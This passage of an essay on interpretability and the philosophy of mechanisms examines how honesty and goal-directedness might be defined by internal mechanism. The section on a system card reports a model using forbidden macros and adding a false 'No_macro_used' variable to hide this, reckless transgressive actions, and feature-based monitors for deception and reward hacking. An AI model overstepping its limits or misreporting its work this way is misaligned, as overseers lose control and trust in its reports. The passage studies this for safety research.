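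To show that two kinds of lie have different realizers, researchers would need to find parts of a model whose removal stops it from telling sycophantic lies but not from inventing statistics, and other parts whose removal stops it from inventing statistics but not from telling sycophantic lies. Steering experiments are a start, but the effects so far are small. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the log-probability gap between right and wrong answers changed by only 0.05 to 0.07 on average. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* finds that being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it. Pandey found heads that are important for both sycophancy and judging false statements, which is better evidence for a shared part, at least in transformers and for simple facts.

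Further training can also make the signals diverge. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary truths and tested them on sycophantic lies in two Llama models. The probes scored 0.74 in both models before assistant training, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards.

### Internal readings in a system card

AI developers have begun to use such readings as evidence about their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. For a section on the model's internals, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split activations into many features with narrower meanings, and a verbalizer, which turns activations into short English descriptions.

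*Section 4b*, an outside summary of that part of the card, describes how Anthropic searched training transcripts for worrying behaviour. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. An automatic system regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those where one of these features was in the top 1% of its activations. It then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

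TechRadar reported that in one case the model was instructed not to use macros, which are small programs inside a document, but used them and added a variable suggesting that it hadn't. According to the blogger akulakov, the variable was called "No_macro_used" and nothing else in the code referred to it. The verbalizer described the model's state as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but nothing about this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

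The case is persuasive mainly because the code contains a variable that does nothing except make a false claim, which is good evidence of deception even without reading the model's internals. The verbalizer's description agrees, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. Activations contain information about the text the model is writing, so a verbalizer could recognize that the code looks like a trick, as a human reader would, without detecting the model's reason for writing it.

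According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, the verbalizer may make things up, and Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if it keeps appearing at different positions in the text. This helps rule out random errors but is less useful against systematic ones, because the same tool reads closely related activations from a single transcript and could repeat its mistake. The features have a similar weakness. One that Anthropic labelled as guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active on words like "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. It could represent the model's view of its own plan or just the meaning of those words.

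Anthropic also made causal claims about destructive actions, reporting in the same summary that positive emotions inside the model reduced deliberation and made such actions more likely. A causal test of the deception features would be more informative than further agreement between readings. If suppressing a feature made the model stop adding false variables but left its coding ability intact, the feature would probably be part of the mechanism and not just a sign of it.

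Two months later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. Even if this is right, the model is deceptive only if it is also trying to give someone a false belief, since it could represent an action as forbidden and still perform it openly.

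The flagging system is better suited to finding deception than to ruling it out, because ruling it out would require a complete list of mechanisms. The threshold selects the top 1% of activations whether deception is common or rare, so the number of flagged transcripts doesn't measure how often the model deceives.

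## Goal-directedness: one mechanism or several

Goals are easier to study than honesty in one respect, because researchers can train a small network to play a video game, move the prize and see where the network goes. They can then ask whether "the network is pursuing the prize" describes only its behaviour or also something inside it.

### Goals as predictions of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an account based on behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. On this account, we are justified in saying that a system has goals when this helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without knowing anything about its code.

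MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a goal that the system might have, written as a utility function $U$ that gives each outcome a score. They then construct a set of model agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence but are otherwise as random as possible. The system's MEG is how much better the best of these models predicts its decisions than random guessing does:

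$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q \in Q_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log q(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and $Q_U$ is the set of model agents. $D$ ranges over the system's decisions, $s_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $n_D$ is the number of actions available at $D$.

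MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives this an 80% chance, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

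A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving such a mouse a negative score could fix this.

Other limits are harder to remove. Because the MEG score adds up over decisions, a thermostat that made 100 correct choices between "on" and "off" would score about 69, while a mouse that took the only correct turning at each of ten junctions would score about 6.9. That does not make the thermostat ten times as goal-directed. The score also falls when a goal is easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal in a small grid from one square to as many as four, the best policies scored lower, because more policies would have reached the goal anyway. MEG therefore measures how much evidence a system's behaviour provides of a goal, and a system can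 have a goal without providing much evidence.

MEG also can't always distinguish ends from means. Suppose a trading program's choices affect next week's profit only through tomorrow's sales. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the program scores at least as high for tomorrow's sales as for next week's profit, so we couldn't tell from the scores whether it was pursuing sales for their own sake.

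Most importantly for a definition by mechanism, two systems with the same policy in the same environment always have the same maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), whatever mechanisms produce that policy.

### Three ways to reach room 12

Three robots could deliver parcels to room 12 of an office building by different mechanisms. The first searches over a world model. It uses an internal map to predict where different routes would take it and chooses one that ends at room 12. The second steers by a represented target. It stores the position of room 12 and always turns towards it, without comparing routes. The third follows learned heuristics, such as "turn left at the lift" and "go straight on past the window", none of which refers to room 12.

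All three robots deliver the parcels, so each mechanism may realize goal-directedness. A disjunctive definition would identify being goal-directed with having one of the three mechanisms. The search robot also needs to represent its target, so the second mechanism on the list has to be defined as a represented target without search.

### The lookup table and the thermostat

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far. He thought it would have no intelligence, however sensible its replies. A similar machine could navigate mazes by storing the best move for every possible maze and position. Its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) would be as high as a perfect planner's.

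Under the working definition, a goal-directed model selects outputs because they lead towards some outcome. Whether the table qualifies depends on what "because" means. Each move is in the table because someone worked out that it leads to the exit, but the machine only looks the move up. If the history of a move is enough, the table is goal-directed, and so is almost any network that training has rewarded for reaching some outcome. If the machine itself has to select moves by their results, the table is not goal-directed, and neither are some collections of heuristics. The table is itself an extreme collection of heuristics, with one rule for every situation.

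A complete lookup table is also physically impossible for all but small mazes. If each square of a 15-by-15 grid can be open or a wall, there are $2^{225}$ layouts, which is more than $10^{67}$. A network that solves most new mazes of this size must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking each one up.

The thermostat raises the opposite problem. It has a represented target, the temperature on its dial, which anyone can edit by turning the dial. A definition that includes represented targets therefore includes thermostats, while one that requires search excludes them. The thermostat only partly fits the working definition. It switches the heater off once the room is warm enough, as a goal-directed system should. But if someone replaced the heater with an air conditioner, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder.

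A planner with a fixed model of the world would make a similar mistake if someone secretly changed the rules, so the thermostat's mistake doesn't by itself show that it was never pursuing a temperature. When we say that a system "would select different outputs if those led there instead", we have to specify what changes, which could be the position of the target, the obstacles on the way, or the effects of the actions.

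### Two agents that act alike in training

Moving a target can show whether an agent pursues the target itself or just goes where the target was during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

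In the training levels, an agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right make the same moves, and each has the same MEG for both goals. Suppose instead that the coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and each agent chooses once between going left and going right. The agent that always goes right moves towards the coin only half the time, so its MEG for the coin is 0, but its MEG for the right-hand end is still 0.69.

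More levels of the same sort would never separate these agents, but a few levels of a different sort might. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much less common when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original result and found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere.

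"Heading right" was only a guess about the original agent's goal. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The training method also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. A researcher who had looked for the agent's goal in the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. So a part of a network that resembles a goal might not be what controls the network's actions.

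Langosco and colleagues also considered a policy that, like a very small lookup table, has memorized one path through a maze and moves at random anywhere else. They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent pursuing some square rather than a device following arbitrary rules. The probability was above 99.9% on the memorized path but fell to about 7% when the policy started from a different square and got stuck. A policy that kept going to the place where the goal used to be still scored above 99.9%. The calculation can therefore distinguish memorization from pursuit of the wrong goal, but only when something has changed since training.

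### A maze network with an editable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

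Distances in the maze partly predicted whether the network went to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separated, was right 82.4% of the time. Straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. It would not affect a planner that compared only the lengths of routes. This suggests that the network is drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, which fits a represented target better than a careful search.

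Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

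The researchers could also edit the target directly by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen place in one channel. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured their control by the average probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the network has only about a 3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

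These results are good evidence that the network represents a target and that this representation steers its actions. They also show why a single entry on a list of mechanisms may not be enough to describe one network. This network tracks the cheese in several redundant ways, and it also tends to go to a corner, a tendency for which Mini and colleagues identified no circuit.

### Planning in Sokoban

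Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed DRC, a network that plays Sokoban very well without being given a model of the game's rules. It also solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. This could mean that it plans, or that it has learned complicated heuristics that look like planning.

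Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to determine whether the agent plans by examining its network's activations. They say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. For each square of the board, they trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

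To test whether the network uses these routes, the researchers built levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never step here" to the activations for squares on the short path, and the direction for the first move of the long path to the activations for the appropriate square. Depending on the layer, the agent solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases. Directions from untrained probes worked in about 30% of cases. A similar edit to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% with untrained probes.

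Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples. In some, the plan first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In others, the plan changed after the researchers added or removed walls. The plans also became more accurate on average when the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, as one would expect if it were still searching during those steps.

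Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the search to the weights of another DRC network. They found that particular channels directly store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. When they prevented the 59 channels that store routes from carrying information from one step to the next, the proportion of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. It fell by 10.5 points when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3 points with a random 37 of the route channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

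Small sets of weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of parts in four more networks trained from different random weights. The original network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied its route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

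These findings make it hard to distinguish search from heuristics. "Extend the route one more square in the same direction" and "erase a route that hits a wall" are simple local rules. Neither is planning by itself, but together they carry out a search from both ends. We can therefore describe the same network as searching, if we look at its algorithm, or as applying heuristics, if we look at its individual weights. Search and heuristics can be separate entries on a list of mechanisms only if "heuristics" means rules that don't together carry out a search.

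The network's goal also differs slightly from the one in its training. Training took away 0.1 points for every step, but the network doesn't store a lower value for longer routes. It usually picks short routes only because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. They present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues its own goals through internal reasoning. That conclusion depends on treating the strength of a route's activation as the value the network assigns to it, and they acknowledge that this differs in several ways from a standard value function.

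### Goals in language models

Language models also plan, at least briefly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented the word "rabbit" as a target, and that representation steered what it wrote. But Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations of Haiku's behavior hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on weights covers every input.

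Behavioural tests can cover more situations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid confusing a lack of effort with a lack of ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

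$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random actions, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score the model would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it manages 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness score is (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.7. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

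The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In the tower task, the models could measure a block as often as they liked, but the measurements were unreliable. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.

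The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable about each model. But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stopped taking measurements for that reason could be pursuing a different goal very effectively.

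Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and examined its internal representations. The model had to find its way to a goal square in grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but was less reliable when the key had no use. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Similarly, in a game that rewarded opening chests, the agents of Langosco and colleagues went out of their way to collect more keys than they could use.

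Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructions were blurry, but they usually put the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. If the reconstructions accurately reflect how the model represents the grid, many of its mistakes came from errors in that representation and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

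This is a promising way to separate what a model represents from what it pursues, but the result needs caution. A square offers at most three wrong moves, so some wrong moves would match a blurry map by chance. The model's moves also agreed with the real grid more often than with the reconstruction (about 87% of the time against 82.5%), so the probes missed something the model used. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. To change them, the researchers had to replace activations in all the layers at once, and at different positions in the text. The reconstructed map therefore hasn't passed the causal test that the maze network's channels passed.

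Written reasoning further complicates the search for a mechanism. A probe predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66% of the time afterwards. Over the same period, the accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% to 60%. One interpretation is that the model's activations shift from describing the grid to preparing the next move. If the model works out its route in writing, the text is also part of the mechanism, and researchers who examine only the activations at one moment will miss that part.

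### Which predictions depend on the mechanism

Suppose an agent reliably reached a target in training, but researchers don't know which of the three mechanisms it has. For each mechanism, the table gives the most likely results of several tests.

| Test | Search over a world model | Represented target without search | Learned heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar setting | Reaches the target | Reaches the target | Reaches the target |
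| A new wall across the usual route | Finds another route | May get stuck against the wall | Depends on whether a rule happens to fit |
| An edit to the represented target | Plans a route to the new target | Heads for the new target | There is nothing to edit |
| More time before acting | Often does better | No improvement | No improvement |

Only the result in the first row is the same for every mechanism, because training selected the agent for it. In Block's terms, success in familiar settings is a D property. A researcher who knows only the disjunction can rely on this success, but learns almost nothing from it beyond what was already in the agent's training record.

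The other rows are more informative because the mechanisms give different results. The Sokoban networks do better with more time, and their plans changed when walls appeared, so they fit the first column. The maze network fits the second column better, since researchers could partly redirect it by editing one activation. The Sokoban experiments of Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route but not its destination, so they don't count as editing a target. GPT-OSS-20B is harder to place because its activations contain information about the goal and the next few moves, but nobody has yet redirected it by editing a specific representation of the goal.

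Identifying an agent's mechanism does not identify its target. In a level with a coin at the right-hand end, one agent could search for a route to the coin and another for a route to the right-hand end. Both would use the same kind of mechanism and find a way round a new wall, but they would go to different places if someone moved the coin. We can therefore use the list of mechanisms to predict where an agent will go only if the list includes what each one is aimed at.

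A definition of goal-directedness also has to allow for several targets in one agent. Suppose engineers silenced the eleven channels that Mini and colleagues found, to stop the maze network from going to the cheese. Unidentified circuits might still lead it there. If they didn't, the network would probably head for the top-right corner, and the engineers would have changed its destination without making it less goal-directed.

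## What makes a mechanistic definition non-arbitrary

Mini and colleagues had evidence that eleven channels in the maze network represent the cheese, because copying in activations from another maze often changed where the network went. Every definition by mechanism relies on matches like this between a description and the parts of a network. If any description could match any network, every model would have all the mechanisms listed for honesty and all those listed for dishonesty. Philosophers faced the same problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a particular program.

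### Rocks, walls and programs

In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple type, with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a rock and a program that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam assumed that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. The rock therefore goes through different states in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, which we can call $s_1$ to $s_7$. Putnam then defined two disjunctive states:

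$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7 \qquad\qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6$$

The rock switches between $a$ and $b$ every minute, just as the program switches between A and B. The states in each disjunction need not have anything in common except the label Putnam gave them.

Searle (2002) makes a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 address. He says that some pattern in the movement of the molecules in the wall behind him has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. He contrasts computers with carburettors, which nobody thinks could be made out of pigeons. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas almost anything can count as a 0 or a 1.

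An honest model, like a carburettor, has to do certain things. It must make certain assertions in certain circumstances, and a rock makes none. Arbitrariness threatens claims about mechanism. Two models might behave identically even though only one overrides a detected falsehood, and we want that difference to be a fact about the models.

Chalmers objects that the rock only happened to go from $a$ to $b$. To run the program, it would have to go from $a$ to $b$ however it came to be in $a$, even if something had knocked it at 12:03. The match must also cover any steps in the program that didn't occur during those seven minutes. Some critics of Putnam complain instead that $a$ and $b$ are unnatural states, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he doubts there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

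Chalmers then shows that these requirements are still too weak. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Each combination of clock state and dial position is a separate physical state, and there are enough combinations to match every step of any program without inputs, including steps that never occur.

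His own solution uses programs whose states have several components. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this solution as requiring the object to have separate parts that correspond to the components and affect one another as the program specifies. The philosopher Shagrir argues that even under this requirement, some objects run several complex programs at once.

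### Swapping parts of two runs

Researchers can test claims about what a network would do by changing its activations and running it again. Causal abstraction turns such tests into a definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts of the network, and changing a part has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Chimpanzees have learned this task, but pigeons have not. A natural algorithm first sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and sets $B_2$ the same way for the second pair. It then answers "yes" if $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

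Here is a simplified version of their network. Each object has a label, 0 or 1, and $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the four labels. Four neurons compute

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4) \qquad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

and the network answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2 = h_3 + h_4$. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ and $h_2$ together correspond to $B_1$, with both at zero when the first pair matches. An interchange intervention tests it by copying part of one run into another:

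1. Run the network on the labels 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the network answers "no".
2. Run it on 0, 1, 1, 1 and record the first two neurons, which are $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 1$.
3. Run it on 1, 1, 0, 1 again, but replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the recorded values. Both sums are now 1, so the network answers "yes".
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It takes $B_1 = 0$ from the second set of labels and keeps $B_2 = 0$ from the first, so it also answers "yes".

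Researchers repeat this swap with many pairs of inputs and for each variable. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

A trained network rarely stores each variable in its own neurons. In earlier work on a network trained for this task, Geiger and others could not match groups of neurons to $B_1$ and $B_2$. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same activations along different axes. A function that redescribes activations in this way is called an alignment map.

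An alignment map can greatly change how we describe a circuit. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which one gate checks whether the first pair matches and another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. The output copies the second gate, so the first gate doesn't affect the output. Nothing in the circuit computes $B_2$ on its own, but $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the two gates agree, so we can redescribe the circuit as if it contained $B_2$. Under this description, the circuit runs the two-step algorithm. But to set $B_1$ to 0, researchers have to fix the first gate and also replace the second gate's rule with one that uses only the last two objects. That seems more like building a new circuit than finding out how the old one works.

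### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. With no limit on the alignment map, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, at least for swaps between runs on real inputs. The proof uses five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
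2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each step of the algorithm a neuron of its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The researchers think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they acknowledge settings where the second or third fails. Roughly, the map succeeds because it can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and choose activations that lead to the same answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to pass on the result.

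Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity. On the task with two pairs, a rotation matched the two-step algorithm well in a small network's early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps, themselves neural networks, matched it almost perfectly in all three layers. They even reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map, and the researchers suspect that their maps were too small.

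The experiments also included Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each prompt introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then described Kristi giving something away, so the correct next word was "Juana". The two smallest models never learned this task. Non-linear maps matched even untrained models of every size to a simple algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so the experiments show a wider problem than the theorem proves.

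If researchers could use any map between models and algorithms, two models with the same behaviour would fit all the same algorithms. A disjunctive definition such as "mechanism 1 or mechanism 2" would then provide no information beyond the behaviour that the mechanisms were supposed to explain.

Another experiment suggests a solution. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned to produce the right answers for particular names rather than learning where the model represents who is giving something to whom.

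### Why limit the map

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map connects the two. Such a map always gives researchers control over the network, at least in principle. If they only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one time, the map would seem to be enough.

But researchers almost always also want to know how a model will respond to new inputs, how further training will change it, and how it will handle tasks they can describe only vaguely. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she should also be able to compare shapes with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. An explanation that covered only shapes and faces wouldn't support this prediction.

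Geiger and colleagues give this as the reason to limit the map. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

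Linearity is a working assumption that some networks violate. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored a symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the direction. No linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large language model, but they expect suitable limits on the map to differ between brains and networks, and perhaps between tasks. Sutter and colleagues conclude that no principled way exists to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Their experiment with new names suggests that researchers can partly avoid having to strike this balance by checking what the map predicts.

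### What two mechanisms might share

If one definition is to cover two mechanisms that both make models agree with false claims, the mechanisms should have something else in common. The most obvious candidate is their causal role under intervention. This criterion excludes the gate that checks the first pair, because the gate has no effect on the answer, even though a probe could read the right information from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly think explanations should match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. But given a flexible enough map, any two networks that solve the same task share all their causal roles, so the criterion works only if something else limits the map.

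Researchers can also test whether a description of the mechanism predicts what the model does in cases they didn't use to find it. Sutter and colleagues' maps fail this test because they didn't work on new names. Kästner and Crook give a successful example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this weakness, but it was easy to explain once researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. The result of such a test depends on which new cases researchers choose. Sutter and colleagues' maps did very well on new examples with familiar names, so anyone who had tested only those would have accepted them.

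Requiring the map to be simple helps prevent it from performing the computation attributed to the algorithm. But a map with a simple form can still fit a great deal. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space, for example, has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task. A strict limit on complexity would also reject real mechanisms that store information non-linearly. And what looks simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, as the example of "grue" and "bleen" showed.

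The philosopher Richard Boyd, who developed the theory of homeostatic property clusters, looked for a shared cause that keeps a kind's properties together. In AI models, that cause could be a training pressure, such as raters rewarding agreement. Defining the kind by that cause would exclude a model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia only because its training data said so. We would have no reason to expect that model to flatter its users as well.

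But a single training pressure can produce different mechanisms, such as the override in one model and matching in another. And if an engineer copied the override into a new model by hand, it would work the same way despite its different origin. Shared origins are therefore better evidence of what else a model has learned than of what will happen if researchers silence a component.

In 1983, David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that things that share them really resemble one another. He thought that the most natural properties belong to fundamental physics and that other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined from those. This excludes a property like "misreporting before 2027 or being indifferent to truth afterwards". Lewis may have been right about what makes a grouping good, but researchers cannot measure naturalness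 in his sense, because nobody could write out a definition of honesty in terms of fundamental physics, let alone compare its length with a rival's. Geiger and colleagues note that an appeal to naturalness also goes beyond what manipulation and control can establish.

Under Carl Craver's 2007 criterion of mutual manipulability, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and bringing about the behaviour changes the part. Researchers can measure both effects. Cutting a computer's power supply would stop a model from lying, but prompting the model to lie doesn't affect the power supply, so the power supply isn't part of the mechanism. A signal that appears with every lie is also not part of the mechanism if removing the signal doesn't affect the lying.

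Self-repair complicates this test because a backup can hide the effect of removing a part that normally produces a lie. Researchers also can't make a model lie without changing its input, which affects many components that have nothing to do with lying. Even when the test works, it identifies the parts of a mechanism in one system but doesn't show whether another system's mechanism is of the same type.

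The first three criteria are more useful together than alone. Limiting the map keeps a shared causal role from being trivial, and new cases can reveal that the map is still too flexible. Shared origins provide further evidence about where to expect a mechanism, and mutual manipulability provides evidence about which parts it includes.

### Where a mechanism ends

Researchers can apply all these criteria only after deciding what they are trying to explain. In a 2009 paper on mechanisms and natural kinds, Craver argued that human interests always play a part in this decision. These interests help determine which mechanisms we use to define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. Craver was criticizing Boyd's approach, which was supposed to find kinds in the world without relying on such choices.

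Suppose a model stores the true US poverty rate but reports a false one. A company that wants to prevent false reports might say the mechanism begins where the model starts to misreport the figure. A researcher who wants to know how the model can contradict itself would also include the part that stores the true figure. Both can use mutual manipulability, but they will draw different boundaries because they are explaining different things.

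Williams and colleagues see the same dependence on purpose in sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. Depending on the experimenter's settings, one broad feature may split into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that every network has a single true set of features, which would make this splitting seem like a failure. They suggest judging each set by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, and argue that each network has one ideal explanation that researchers are trying to recover.

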